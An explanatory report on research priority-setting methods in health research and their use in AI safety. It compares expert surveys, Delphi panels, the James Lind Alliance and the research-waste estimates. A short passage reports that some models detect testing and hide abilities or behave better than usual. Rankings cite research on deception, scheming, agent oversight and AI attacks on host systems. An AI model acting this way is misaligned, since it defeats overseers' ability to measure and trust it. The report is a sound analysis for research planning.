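# Research priority-setting methods from health and conservation, and their use for AI safety research

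## What research priority setting is, and how AI safety has done it so far

Research priority setting means using an organised procedure to decide which research questions deserve money and time before others. Scientists and funders constantly make such choices without a procedure. Programme officers pick among proposals, laboratory heads follow hunches, and researchers drift towards whatever the best-known groups in their field already study. A priority-setting exercise makes some of those choices through steps that an outsider can inspect and repeat. Health researchers have run such exercises for decades, and conservation scientists took them up in the 2000s. Since 2025, specialists in artificial intelligence (AI) safety research have begun to run their own. AI safety research aims to prevent harm from AI systems, whether through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control.

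A research priority-setting exercise has four parts. The first is a list of options, which may be questions, topics or projects. The second is a panel of people whose ratings or votes decide the result. Most panels rate each option against one or more criteria, which are stated standards such as importance or answerability. The third is a rule for combining the panel's judgements, which may be an average, a vote, a formula over several scores, or discussion until nobody objects. The fourth is someone to act on the result, usually a funder, a ministry or the researchers themselves. Any of these parts can determine the outcome. A question left off the list cannot be chosen, a panel of surgeons will favour different questions from a panel of patients, and two rules can produce different winners from the same ratings. If nobody acts on the result, the exercise only records the panel's opinions.

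Health research began to formalise priority setting because thousands of separate funding decisions, each sensible to the funder who made it, had produced an imbalance that nobody chose. In 1990 the Commission on Health Research for Development, an independent international body, estimated that developing countries bore more than 90 per cent of the world's preventable loss of life, while only about 5 per cent of spending on health research went to their problems. Governments and aid agencies wanted a way to compare unlike projects, such as a vaccine trial and a study of how rural clinics distribute existing drugs, and a record of reasons to show people whose projects were not funded.

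The Delphi method is a common way to collect a panel's judgements in medicine, and now in AI. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, developed it in the 1950s. Panel members need not meet. In the first round, each member gives ratings privately, often with written reasons. The organisers then send everyone the spread of the group's ratings and the reasons, without names, and each member may keep or change their ratings. This repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until agreement passes a threshold. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for this procedure. Anonymity reduces the influence of status and conformity, and a second look removes disagreement caused only by misreading a definition. Disagreement that remains after the last round is more likely to be real. The method reveals this disagreement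 but does not resolve it.

Four AI exercises are formal or large enough to compare with the older work. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, ranked 105 technical research areas for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They present it as the first attempt to quantify expert judgement across the whole technical field; earlier overviews had described the field without ranking it. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues, a team around the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, ranked 24 risks by the Delphi method. Scientists who met in Singapore agreed on a joint text, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, in 2025, and a second meeting led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). Most recently, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues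 (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, ranked 68 projects for RAND and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems. AI security overlaps heavily with AI safety research. It covers model theft, AI-assisted hacking, and the containment of AI systems that might attack the computers they run on.

### The lists

O'Brien and colleagues started from the published literature, chiefly a 2024 overview of unsolved safety problems in large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots). They divided the field into 20 categories containing 105 smaller areas. About 15 specialists reviewed the draft in one-to-one conversations in October and November 2024 and suggested additions, cuts and rewordings, and a pilot in December tested the questions. They included only technical work on the model or its immediate surroundings, such as its design, its behaviour, the tests people run on it and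 the machines that hold it. They deliberately excluded policy, governance and the study of social effects.

Gekker and colleagues sent 30 invitations for scoping interviews and held five, which produced 60 possible projects. Participants in a later workshop added ideas, and the researchers merged duplicates, which left 68. The projects are of very different kinds, so a national strategy for deterring other states from stealing AI models competes with tamper-proof hardware for storing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

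The Delphi team used the existing taxonomy of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 kinds, including unfair discrimination, fraud, job losses and AI systems with dangerous capabilities. These are all harms, and turning a ranking of harms into a ranking of research questions takes a further judgement. Power centralisation, the concentration of wealth and control among those who own powerful AI, was among the five risks rated most severe. Saeri and colleagues discuss competition policy, labour protections and governance arrangements as remedies for it. The 105 technical areas in the IAPS survey included no research on these remedies, and someone who read only the IAPS ranking would not learn of the omission.

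The Singapore texts describe the field under broad headings, with open problems beneath each, rather than listing comparable options. The 2025 headings were assessing risk, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. Casper and Mindermann add a fourth, societal resilience, arguing that growing numbers of misuse and malfunction incidents show that prevention alone is not enough.

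### The panels

For the IAPS survey, O'Brien and colleagues invited researchers who were first authors on the key publications in each area, some of their co-authors, and other specialists found through literature searches and consultations. Of the 515 people invited between December 2024 and February 2025, 53 (about 10%) responded. They rated only areas they knew, giving 546 assessments, or roughly five per area. Of the 43 who described themselves, about half worked in universities and most of the rest in industry or non-profit organisations. One gave government as their main affiliation.

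The Delphi panel was much larger, with 272 people in 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Members needed either two years in a relevant post or three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. They again judged only the risks they claimed expertise in, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

Of the fourteen people who rated importance at the RAND and Irregular workshop, seven came from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They were recruited through professional networks and took part unpaid, under a rule against attributing remarks to individual speakers. Seven more experts scored effort in separate interviews. The authors disclose that Irregular sells some of the services the agenda recommends.

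More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 Singapore text, so they were a panel only in a loose sense. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, officials of government safety institutes, academics and campaigners. A steering committee that includes the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao oversaw the process. Everyone took part in a personal capacity.

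### The rules

The IAPS survey has the simplest arithmetic. Respondents read a short description of an area and marked, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), how far they accepted two statements. The statement on importance was that solving the area's core challenges and putting the solutions into use "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI, with severe harm defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic impact. The other concerned tractability, which in general means how much progress one can expect a given amount of money and time to buy. Here the amount was fixed: about $10 million of additional, targeted investment over the next two years would lead to "significant, measurable advancements" on the area's underlying challenges. O'Brien and colleagues then averaged each set of marks and multiplied the averages:

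promise score = mean importance × mean tractability

The maximum score is 25. Multiplying favours areas that do well on both importance and tractability over areas that excel on one. Access control and interface hardening, which means restricting who can reach a model and through which channels, averaged 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability, a product of 13.06. An area averaging 3.75 on each would have the same sum but a higher product, 14.06. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on either question. For the list of the 15 most promising areas, they also required an average of at least 4 on both, though two areas on the published list averaged only 3.86 and 3.50 for tractability.

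Because of the fixed sum and the two-year window, research that needs ten years or $200 million gets a low tractability mark however sound it is, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore printed a separate table of areas that scored high on importance but much lower on tractability. Most of these concern security engineering, such as protecting the software supply chain or managing the keys to model weights.

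Gekker and colleagues used a steeper scale. Workshop participants each marked importance from 1 to 5 on their own, then discussed their reasons. Before averaging, the researchers replaced the five marks with −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 to match the wording of the scoring guide, so a 5 counted ten times as much as a 4. The highest average on the list, 46.89, means that between about 41 and 52 per cent of the raters gave that project a 5.

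To get from importance to value for money, the researchers added two more numbers. One was effort, as the seven further experts scored it, which took in organisational complexity, coordination and technical difficulty as well as expense. The other was a count of existing efforts that two researchers compiled from public sources covering roughly the past five years. The formula is:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

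The added 1 stands for the new project. If three groups already work on a problem, a fourth gets credit for a quarter of the value. A project with importance 40 and effort 4 scores 10 when nobody else is working on the problem and 2.5 when three groups are. Among the 20 projects with tabulated scores, importance varies about fivefold and cost-effectiveness more than a hundredfold, so a project's rank on the second list depends mostly on effort and the number of groups already working on the problem.

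The Delphi study does not include tractability. For each risk, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to 2030. The top level meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to democratic institutions on a civilisational scale. Weighting the levels by the points gives a mean severity between 1 and 5. The experts did this twice, once assuming that organisations carry on as now and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" countermeasures. Saeri and colleagues also asked which sectors and actors were most vulnerable to each risk and which actors were responsible for dealing with it. For those questions they set a strict test of consensus, with at least 90 per cent of answers within one point of the median and more than 60 per cent exactly on it. They did not apply this test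 to severity because the experts had given distributions rather than single ratings.

Saeri and colleagues caution against treating the gap between the two scenarios as a measure of tractability. Mean severity was 0.36 to 0.53 points lower with countermeasures, and the chance of catastrophe fell most for risks where it had started high. A larger drop may mean that a risk is easier to reduce, that countermeasures are already under way, or only that a high number has further to fall. The researchers say their ranking is based on perceived danger, not on the costs and benefits of reducing it.

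The Singapore contributors used no scores. Lead writers wrote the report around the two-day meeting of May 2026, and its authority comes from the range of people named on it. For each policy field, the report lists the research directions its contributors consider most urgent but does not rank them, so a funder who can pay for only one gets no help in choosing. The priorities for biological security, for example, include studies of how much a model adds to a would-be attacker's abilities, filters that keep dangerous material out of training data, and the screening of commercial DNA orders.

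### What came out on top

The table below lists the top five entries in each scored ranking, with their scores. The scales differ, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Rank | O'Brien and colleagues: research areas by promise score | Saeri and colleagues: risks by mean severity | Gekker and colleagues: projects by importance | Gekker and colleagues: projects by cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
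| 1 | Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns (21.25) | Dangerous capabilities (3.49) | National AI deterrence strategy (46.89) | AI security resource hub (2.29) |
| 2 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations (20.22) | Competitive dynamics (3.49) | Information and incident sharing (46.75) | Specifications for top-tier red-teaming (1.27) |
| 3 | Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion (20.19) | Weapons and cyberattacks (3.49) | Permission frameworks for AI agents (46.00) | Incident response playbooks (1.00) |
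| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of LLM agents (19.70) | Power centralisation (3.47) | Confidential computing (42.73) | Risk management framework for AI agents (0.84) |
| 5 | Cyber evaluations (19.13) | False information (3.44) | Secure code generation (41.00) | Threat modelling of AI attacks on its own host (0.65) |

The IAPS respondents favoured research on measurement. The top area was forecasting which abilities will appear as developers make models larger, and six of the top ten concerned tests for dangerous capabilities. Every area on the interaction of several AI agents ranked in the top 30, while classical machine-learning theory came near the bottom. All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions. O'Brien and colleagues take this as a sign that there is useful work a funder could start now.

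The Delphi panel scored its top five risks almost equally, with 0.05 points between first and fifth. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Even with countermeasures, they put five risks above 10 per cent and all 24 above 5 per cent. When Saeri and colleagues asked the same experts to name the three risks that worried them most, the order changed. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8 per cent, and overreliance on AI, twentieth by severity, rose to eighth.

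No project appears in the top five of both RAND and Irregular columns. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) says this is because the cost-effective priorities are shared groundwork that the field lacks, while the most important ones mostly need government action, large institutions or deep technical research. Gekker and colleagues took the top of both lists, merged near-duplicates and ended with 18 priority areas. One project, protocols for auditing AI companies, scored high on both measures, but they listed it only under importance.

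Two panels can be compared directly on confidential computing, which is hardware that protects a model and its data even while the computer is using them. The IAPS respondents gave it 4.57 for importance and 3.43 for tractability. The RAND and Irregular workshop ranked it fourth for importance, but its cost-effectiveness, 0.02, was the lowest of the 20 tabulated projects. Both panels thus judged it important but hard, despite using different questions and formulas, which is modest evidence that the ratings reflect more than the wording of the forms.

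### Who is to act

All four groups intend their results for others to use. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that funders with under $10 million and up to two years support oversight tools, multi-agent test environments and independent tests of dangerous capabilities. They recommend security infrastructure for funders with more money and two to five years. On the summary page for its *Expert Survey*, IAPS urges the US Congress and agencies such as the National Science Foundation to fund the leading areas, or at least to list them as official priorities. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* ranks harms, and accordingly recommends stronger controls, enforceable rules and international coordination. Casper and Mindermann hope to inform research funding and to encourage rival companies and countries to share safety research. Gekker and colleagues wrote for anyone able to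 take up a project, and commissioned a specialist account of each area with suggested projects and signs of success.

Other groups have written agendas since mid-2025. RAND researchers based *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* on five workshops with specialists in AI safety and weapons deterrence. The National Academies' *Securing AI Systems* (2026), a two-day meeting in the United States that April, was meant to inform a research agenda on protecting AI systems.

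The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, chooses priority research areas itself and offers funding for them. In *Our priority research areas*, it invites proposals for its Alignment Project on two challenges: how to stop AI systems from endangering collective security even when they try to, and how to design systems that do not try to.

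## The research-waste argument in medicine, applied to AI safety

Advocates of priority setting in medicine often cite an estimate that most medical research is wasted. The estimate comes from Chalmers and Glasziou's *Avoidable waste in the production and reporting of research evidence*, published in *The Lancet* in 2009. By waste they meant research effort that yields no usable knowledge because of a poor question, design, publication or report. A sound, published trial showing that a drug doesn't work is not waste in this sense.

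### Four points of loss

Doctors and patients can use a study only if it addresses a question that matters to them, is soundly designed, is published in full, and is described well enough for others to apply. Failure on any one of these wastes the work done on the others.

Chalmers and Glasziou had the least evidence on the choice of questions. An analysis of 334 studies found only nine that compared researchers' priorities with those of patients or clinicians. Some of the mismatches were large. Only 9 per cent of patients with osteoarthritis of the knee wanted more research on drugs, yet more than 80 per cent of randomised trials on the condition tested drugs. Researchers on rheumatoid arthritis had assumed that pain troubled patients most, but for most patients it was fatigue. *Better prioritization to increase research value and decrease waste* later reported that 80 per cent of registered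 rheumatology trials compared a treatment with a placebo, while patients and doctors want to know which of the available drugs works best. These findings do not show how often medical researchers choose the wrong questions, and Chalmers and Glasziou did not offer an estimate.

The data on design were better. More than half of studies began without reference to a systematic review of earlier work. Of 24 trial authors who answered a survey, only 11 had known of the relevant reviews when they planned their trials. Many researchers also failed to conceal which treatment the next patient would receive. Concealment stops doctors from steering healthier patients towards a favoured drug. Of 234 trials in major medical journals, 18 per cent had inadequate concealment and another 26 per cent had unclear concealment.

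Losses at publication are easier to count, because researchers announce studies in conference abstracts or public registers, and others can check years later whether a full report appeared. A review of 79 such follow-ups found full reports for 53 per cent of studies after nine years. Sponsors and researchers caused most of the publication bias by holding back disappointing results, while journal editors contributed little.

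Published reports often leave out information that readers need. Only about 60 per cent of trial reports described the treatment adequately. Researchers could raise that to 90 per cent by following up references and writing to authors, which shows that much of the missing information existed outside the reports.

### The arithmetic behind 85 per cent

Chalmers and Glasziou put the loss at roughly half for each of design, publication and reporting. If d, p and r are the shares lost at those points, the total is:

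waste = 1 − (1 − d) × (1 − p) × (1 − r) = 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5 per cent

Of 100 studies, 50 are published in full, 25 of those have usable reports, and 12 or 13 of those are also free of serious design flaws. The other 87 or 88 are counted as waste, and the published estimate of 85 per cent is this figure rounded down.

The 85 per cent estimate does not account for the choice of questions, so it would be the same if researchers chose every question perfectly. People who use it to argue for priority setting sometimes miss this. For example, Cowan, in *Who decides the priorities for medical research?*, names the mismatch between patients' and researchers' questions as one cause of the 85 per cent. Poor questions are a further loss, and Glasziou and Chalmers (2016), in *Is 85% of health research really “wasted”?*, conceded that a justifiable estimate of that loss is harder to reach.

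The 2016 piece defended the figure against the objection that multiplying the losses counts some studies twice if badly designed studies are the ones that go unpublished. Glasziou and Chalmers answered that their reporting data came only from published studies, so there was no double counting there, and that the link between design and publication was modest. Their case is stronger than they claimed. If half of studies are unpublished and half of the rest are badly reported, 75 per cent are lost before design is considered. The total would therefore still be 75 per cent even if every badly designed study were also unpublished or badly reported.

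They had less support for their suggestion that publishing lost trials and repairing poor reports might recover up to 75 per cent of the waste. Perfect publication and reporting would make 50 studies in 100 usable instead of 12.5, which recovers 37.5 of the 87.5 lost, or 43 per cent.

The result is more sensitive to the size of each loss. If each were 30 per cent, the total loss would be 66 per cent. Some funders have cut one of these losses sharply. The UK's National Institute for Health Research (NIHR), a public funder, raised its publication rate to 98 per cent when the rate for most funders was about 60, according to the PLOS blog post *“High Value, Low Wastage Research” Is More Than Just a Catchphrase Now* (2018). It put researchers under contract and required each project to contribute to the NIHR's own peer-reviewed series within a year of finishing. With a publication rate of 98 per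 cent and the other two losses still at half, the usable share rises from 12.5 to 24.5 per cent without any change in the research questions.

*The Lancet* returned to the subject in 2014 with a series of five papers. Macleod, Michie and colleagues (2014) introduced the series in *Biomedical research* and added a fifth source of waste, the regulation and management of research, including approval procedures out of proportion to a study's risks. They also applied the 85 per cent figure to the $240 billion spent worldwide on life sciences research in 2010, and estimated that $200 billion had been wasted. The series made 17 recommendations and proposed ways to monitor progress. For example, Ioannidis and colleagues (2014) suggested tracking the share of studies that other teams had rigorously replicated.

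The dollar figure is much weaker than the percentage. The loss rates come mainly from clinical trials, but Chalmers and Glasziou had reported that less than 10 per cent of British government and charity spending on biomedical research went to evaluating treatments, while more than two-thirds went to basic research. They thought it reasonable to assume similar losses in other kinds of research. The conversion into money also treats every study as equally expensive, but wasted studies tend to be small. In *Characteristics and Research Waste Among Randomized Clinical Trials in Gastric Cancer*, 47 per cent of the trials with some form of waste had fewer than 200 participants, compared with one in 18 of the rest.

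That gastric cancer study, one of several that counted waste trial by trial, found at least one form of waste in 119 of 137 trials, or 87 per cent. *Characterization changes and research waste in randomized controlled trials of global bariatric surgery over the past 20 years* found it in 143 of 171, or 84 per cent. Both figures are close to 85 per cent, but they depend on a strict definition. *Research waste of randomized controlled trials related to deep brain stimulation* gives that definition: a trial counts as waste if its results never appear in a peer-reviewed journal, if its report covers less than three-quarters of a standard checklist, or if its risk of bias is high or unclear on a single point. Since "unclear" often means that the report left out details of the method, incomplete reporting can be counted as bad design.

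Counting each study as either wasted or not also gives no credit for partial success. Barnett (2025), in *90% of scientific research is crap*, accepts a figure of about this size but distinguishes between fraud, avoidable errors, and studies that missed their target and still taught researchers how to do the next one better. A reader who replied to Glasziou and Chalmers's *Research waste is still a scandal* (2018) worried that strict standards would keep chance findings out of print, since nobody can go back and run baseline tests after an unexpected recovery. Funders mostly accepted the criticism but disliked the word "waste". A group led by British, American and Dutch agencies chose to talk about increasing value instead, because "85 per cent wasted" put people off.

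### What patients ask for and what researchers test

*Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research* (Crowe, Fenton and colleagues, 2015) supplied some of the missing data on the choice of questions. It compared registered studies with the priorities of the first 14 partnerships of the James Lind Alliance, a British initiative that brings patients, carers and clinicians together to agree the most important unanswered questions about a condition. Those partnerships, on conditions such as asthma, stroke and schizophrenia, produced 149 priorities that mentioned 126 treatments. The studies were random samples of 879 non-commercial and 803 commercial studies from an international register, all registered between 2003 and 2012 and recruiting in the UK. The table gives the share of treatments of each type.

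| Type of treatment | Partnership priorities | Non-commercial trials | Commercial trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, vaccines and biologicals | 18.2% | 37.2% | 86.3% |
| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnostics | 23.0% | 29.8% | 11.1% |
| Education, psychological and physical therapies, exercise, social care, diet, service delivery and other | 58.7% | 31.9% | 2.6% |

The printed counts for non-commercial trials add up to 1,036 treatments, not the stated 1,069, but correcting the discrepancy would change the drug share by only about one percentage point.

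Profit explains the commercial column, but not why publicly and charitably funded researchers tested drugs twice as often as patients and clinicians asked about them. Crowe and colleagues suggest that drug trials are easier to design and interpret than trials of, say, psychological therapy, and that some questions never occur to researchers. Funders supported a trial of breathing exercises for asthma only after the asthma partnership had put them on its list. The way funders invite proposals also seems to matter. In an earlier study of British trials from 1980 to 2002, funders who waited for researchers' own ideas supported mainly drug trials, mostly in cancer and heart disease. Health service funders, who named the questions and then invited bids, supported a much wider range of trials.

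The study describes a mismatch but cannot test whether anyone responded to the priority lists, because priorities agreed between 2007 and 2013 could hardly have influenced trials registered from 2003 onwards. The register holds mostly clinical trials, so it may miss research on non-drug treatments that uses other methods. Crowe and colleagues compared types of treatment, not individual questions, so a trial in the right category may still address a question that no patient wanted answered.

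A further problem is that the partnerships remove any question that a recent systematic review has already settled. Where researchers have studied drugs heavily, more drug questions have answers, so the remaining list will lean towards neglected treatments even if the earlier drug trials were well worth doing. Some of the gap is therefore to be expected. Chalmers, a co-founder of the Alliance, was also one of the five authors.

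### The same losses in AI safety

AI safety research could lose value at the same points as medical research. Medicine has counts of how often problems occur in design, publication and reporting. For AI safety, Casper and Mindermann describe comparable problems in the 2026 Singapore text but give no rates, so any overall percentage would be a guess.

Researchers could run a study like Crowe and colleagues' on the choice of questions in AI safety. They could sort a sample of recent papers into the 105 areas of the IAPS survey and compare each area's share of papers with its promise score. Gekker and colleagues took a step in this direction by counting existing efforts, but they did not use the count to check whether the field works on what matters. A comparison with the IAPS scores would reveal less than the medical one did, because O'Brien and colleagues recruited their raters largely from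 the people who wrote the research being assessed. The patients and clinicians in the medical partnerships could expose a mismatch because they did not choose the trials.

Design problems centre on benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to measure what a model can do or tends to do. Casper and Mindermann report consistent gaps between AI agents' performance on benchmarks and their reliability on real tasks. New benchmarks appear regularly, and developers game them or their models reach the maximum score. A benchmark that never measured the intended risk is waste in the medical sense, but one that every model now passes is not, because it may once have been useful.

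Some models can also now tell when they are being tested, and may then hide abilities or behave better than usual. Medical researchers face a milder form of this problem, so they try to hide from patients which treatment they are getting, and can usually do so with a dummy pill. AI researchers are still looking for tests that work even when the model recognises them.

This applies to the tests for dangerous capabilities that dominate the top of the IAPS ranking. A funder could rightly choose to pay for these tests and still waste the money if poor design means they do not predict behaviour outside the laboratory.

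Publication is harder to assess because AI companies' safety experiments are not listed on a register. Sponsors do register medical trials, so researchers can tell that about half of registered trials are never published in full. Outsiders cannot tell how many safety experiments an AI company ran and shelved. Casper and Mindermann want more transparency and secure access for independent testers. They argue that rival companies can share much of their safety work without losing much competitive advantage, as Boeing and Airbus do, at least when it doesn't involve sensitive intellectual property.

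The medical analogy is weakest for unpublished research. An unpublished safety test may still change what the company that ran it releases, whereas an unpublished drug trial is of no use to doctors elsewhere. Some secrecy also protects the public, since a full account of how a model helped testers plan an attack could help an attacker. A publication rule like the NIHR's would work for grant-funded research but would not cover research that companies fund themselves.

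Poor reporting makes results hard to reproduce. The outcome of a test can depend on the tools, memory and surrounding software that the testers gave the model, so Casper and Mindermann want evaluation reports to document the system under test. They also list documentation and reproducibility among the persistent weaknesses of benchmarks. If a report omits the set-up, a second team that gets a different result cannot tell whether the original was wrong or the conditions differed. *Ill informed replications will increase our avoidable waste of research* (Glasziou and Chalmers, 2017) describes how, in medicine, poor design and reporting confound attempts at replication and unpublished negative studies leave the positive ones unchallenged. Medical researchers can measure poor reporting by counting the items missing from agreed checklists, and AI safety researchers would need something similar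 to measure it in their own field.

### Methods that developers do not use

Chalmers and Glasziou's account of waste ends with a usable report. Casper and Mindermann describe a later loss. They write that many recent AI incidents have been "preventable with existing methods", and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers. They give no count, and an incident can seem easier to prevent in hindsight than it was. Their claim is still somewhat credible, because many of the paper's contributors do safety research for a living and would gain from saying that the field mainly needs more of it.

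How far the statement holds depends on the risk. For sexual abuse images of children, Casper and Mindermann call the science comparatively mature and say the obstacles are standardisation, adoption and safeguards that users can easily remove. For other risks, the problem is a lack of knowledge. Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model, and developers do not yet have effective safeguards to stop such models from helping with biological attacks.

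Medical research also loses value after publication. At the 2018 symposium that the PLOS post describes, researchers from the Kimberley region of Australia reported on Aboriginal women whose births had gone badly in ways potentially related to diabetes in pregnancy. In 79 per cent of these cases the woman had no diagnosis of diabetes, partly because of delays in analysing screening tests, so another trial of a diabetes treatment would not have helped her.

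A ranking can hide this kind of loss. The IAPS respondents had to assume, when they rated importance, that people would use an area's solutions. An area whose existing solutions developers ignore could therefore score as high as one where they adopt everything. Gekker and colleagues' cost-effectiveness list comes closer to addressing this, because its leading projects, such as the resource hub and the incident response playbooks, are largely ways of getting organisations to apply what specialists already know. A funder who believes the Singapore statement has reason to fund such projects, and studies of why developers leave out known safeguards, before funding another new method.

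## Collecting questions from patients and clinicians: the James Lind Alliance

The James Lind Alliance was founded in 2004 to correct the kind of mismatch between patients' questions and researchers' trials that Crowe and colleagues later measured. Its first partnership, on asthma, finished in 2007. Whiting (2020) marked the completion of the hundredth partnership, and Crocker, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom*, counted more than 150. Anyone with a connection to a topic can start a partnership, and charities, universities and hospital trusts have done so. The NIHR pays for the Alliance's small central office, but each partnership normally has to find its own money.

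The James Lind Alliance (2021) describes the procedure in a guidebook, now in at least its tenth version. The organisers collect questions from the public, combine them, remove those that research has already answered, and shorten the list by a vote and then by a day of discussion.

### The steering group

A steering group of about 12 patients, carers and clinicians runs the partnership and usually meets every month. The Alliance assigns it an adviser, a trained freelance facilitator who chairs the meetings and has no stake in the topic. A neutral chair makes it hard for the charity or professor who started the exercise to steer it. Members declare their interests, and the group publishes a protocol before collecting any questions.

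The group's most important early decision is the scope. A broad topic such as depression brings in more questions than a small team can easily process, while a narrow one excludes questions people care about. The British Thyroid Foundation's *Our Partnership's aims* says its partnership on thyroid disease covers disease that a professional has diagnosed, and excludes active treatment for thyroid cancer and health services outside the UK. The charity gives long waits for a diagnosis as one reason for the partnership, but people still waiting may have to rely on others to raise their questions.

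### The open survey

The organisers then run a survey, usually for two or three months, with paper copies for people who don't use the internet. They avoid asking for "research questions" because the term might put off people with no research training. Instead, patients and carers write about what matters to them, and clinicians recall consultations in which they did not know how to treat the patient. The survey therefore collects questions that no researcher has yet written down.

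The number of responses varies widely between partnerships. The one on life after stroke received 548 questions from 106 people, and the one on bipolar disorder received 14,398 questions from 3,285 people. The James Lind Alliance sets no minimum and values the variety of responses more than their number. Organisers track respondents' ages, locations and professions, direct publicity at groups that have not replied, and can stop collecting once new answers bring no new themes.

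People choose whether to answer, so the survey overrepresents people who are online, speak English and belong to a patient organisation. Few partnerships have translated their surveys. The organisers of a Dutch partnership on juvenile arthritis found that better-educated people were overrepresented online, and they took paper forms to outpatient clinics. Young children were also missing, so the organisers held focus groups with 10- to 13-year-olds, which added about 90 questions. Two questions that children in later focus groups ranked highest made the final Top 10. One had dropped out of the list during the workshop, and participants restored it partly because the children had ranked it first.

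### Merging the answers

An information specialist, trained to handle large sets of written data, turns the answers into summary questions. The specialist removes anything outside the scope, groups similar answers, and writes one neutral, plainly worded question for each group. Where possible, each question includes a type of patient, a treatment, an alternative to compare it with, and an outcome. The steering group reviews the wording, which cannot change once voting begins.

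Merging similar questions prevents vote-splitting. If ten people ask about ten different foods, each question may get too few votes to reach the shortlist, though all ten people care about diet. But merging can also change what people asked. For a partnership on mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos, the James Lind Alliance prints three answers beside the summary question they fed into. A bereaved carer praised a family doctor who visited or phoned regularly, another praised a hospice nurse's home visits, and a patient was glad to have phone numbers to call. The summary question was whether weekly telephone support during chemotherapy reduces hospital admissions, side effects and anxiety, though none of the three had mentioned weekly calls, chemotherapy or admissions.

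Combining questions can also remove detail. In the partnership on scoliosis, a curvature of the spine, clinicians asked whether a particular drug prevents the condition and whether children with cerebral palsy should wear hip abduction shorts at night. The specialist combined these with questions about exercise, braces and gait into one about the best strategies for prevention. The specialist keeps every original answer beside its summary question in a spreadsheet, which the Alliance publishes so that funders can still find details such as the drug.

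Some answers are not included in any summary question. In a symposium talk (slides in Cowan, Snow and Crocker, 2015), Snow and Crocker asked whether the process is biased against patients and carers, using the example of the type 1 diabetes partnership, which had rejected 22 per cent of the suggested questions. Such a bias is plausible because the specialist sets aside requests for information or advice and remarks about poor awareness, which patients are probably more likely than clinicians to send.

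### Checking that a question is unanswered

Before anyone votes, the specialist looks for existing answers to each summary question in systematic reviews, which collect and assess all the reliable studies on a question. The James Lind Alliance counts a question as unanswered if no reliable review less than three years old addresses it, or if such reviews show that the answer is still uncertain. At a minimum, the specialist searches the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, the national clinical guidelines for England and Scotland, and guidance from the relevant Royal Colleges, the doctors' professional bodies. The steering group publishes a form describing the search.

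This check guards against a kind of waste that Chalmers and Glasziou identified, in which researchers begin studies without looking at earlier work. It also finds questions that have been answered, but whose answers have not reached the people who need them. The dementia partnership passed such questions to the communications team of the Alzheimer's Society, a charity, and the psoriasis partnership made videos in which health professionals discussed them.

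The Alliance's test for whether a question is unanswered is lenient. The Alliance relies on reviews rather than single trials, so a question that one large, sound trial has settled may still count as unanswered if nobody has reviewed the subject. In a field with few reviews, almost every question passes. The Alliance accepts other kinds of evidence for topics such as the organisation of care, and asks only that the search for evidence be proportionate to the partnership's resources. Workshop participants sometimes object that a question already has an answer, and the steering group then has to show that the question is at least broadly open.

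The specialist can also add questions from the research recommendations in reviews and guidelines. Some steering groups leave these out if they are very technical or would outnumber the questions from the public.

### The interim vote

The list now goes back to patients, carers and clinicians, who vote in a second survey. The Alliance suggests a maximum of 60 to 70 questions. Voters either pick the ten most important or pick ten and rank them, in which case their first choice gets ten points and their tenth gets one. The organisers total the points for each group separately, turn the totals into rankings, and add the rankings together. For a list of N questions and two groups:

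combined score = (N + 1 − patients' rank) + (N + 1 − clinicians' rank)

Fifty patients therefore count for as much as 500 clinicians. But a question that both groups find fairly important can outrank the one that matters most to patients. On a list of 40, a question that patients rank first and clinicians rank thirtieth scores 40 + 11 = 51, while a question that both rank fourteenth scores 54. When the groups disagree sharply, a steering group can drop the combined score and shortlist each group's top ten. The partnership on adult social work did this with three groups and arrived at 21 questions.

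A few early partnerships asked people to rate every question on a scale of importance. The James Lind Alliance now advises against this because the scores were too close together to separate the questions. The IAPS survey used a similar scale, and its top five areas had average importance ratings between 4.50 and 5.00. Having people choose ten questions gives a clearer order but does not show how much they value the rest.

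Turnout can be low. Only 75 people voted in the partnership on childhood disability, compared with more than 1,500 in the one on type 2 diabetes. Steering groups sometimes shorten the list before the vote, which can remove unusual concerns. The dementia partnership cut questions that only one or two people had raised. Staff from the Alzheimer's Society helpline then reviewed the cut questions to restore any they knew mattered to people unlikely to have answered the survey.

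### The workshop

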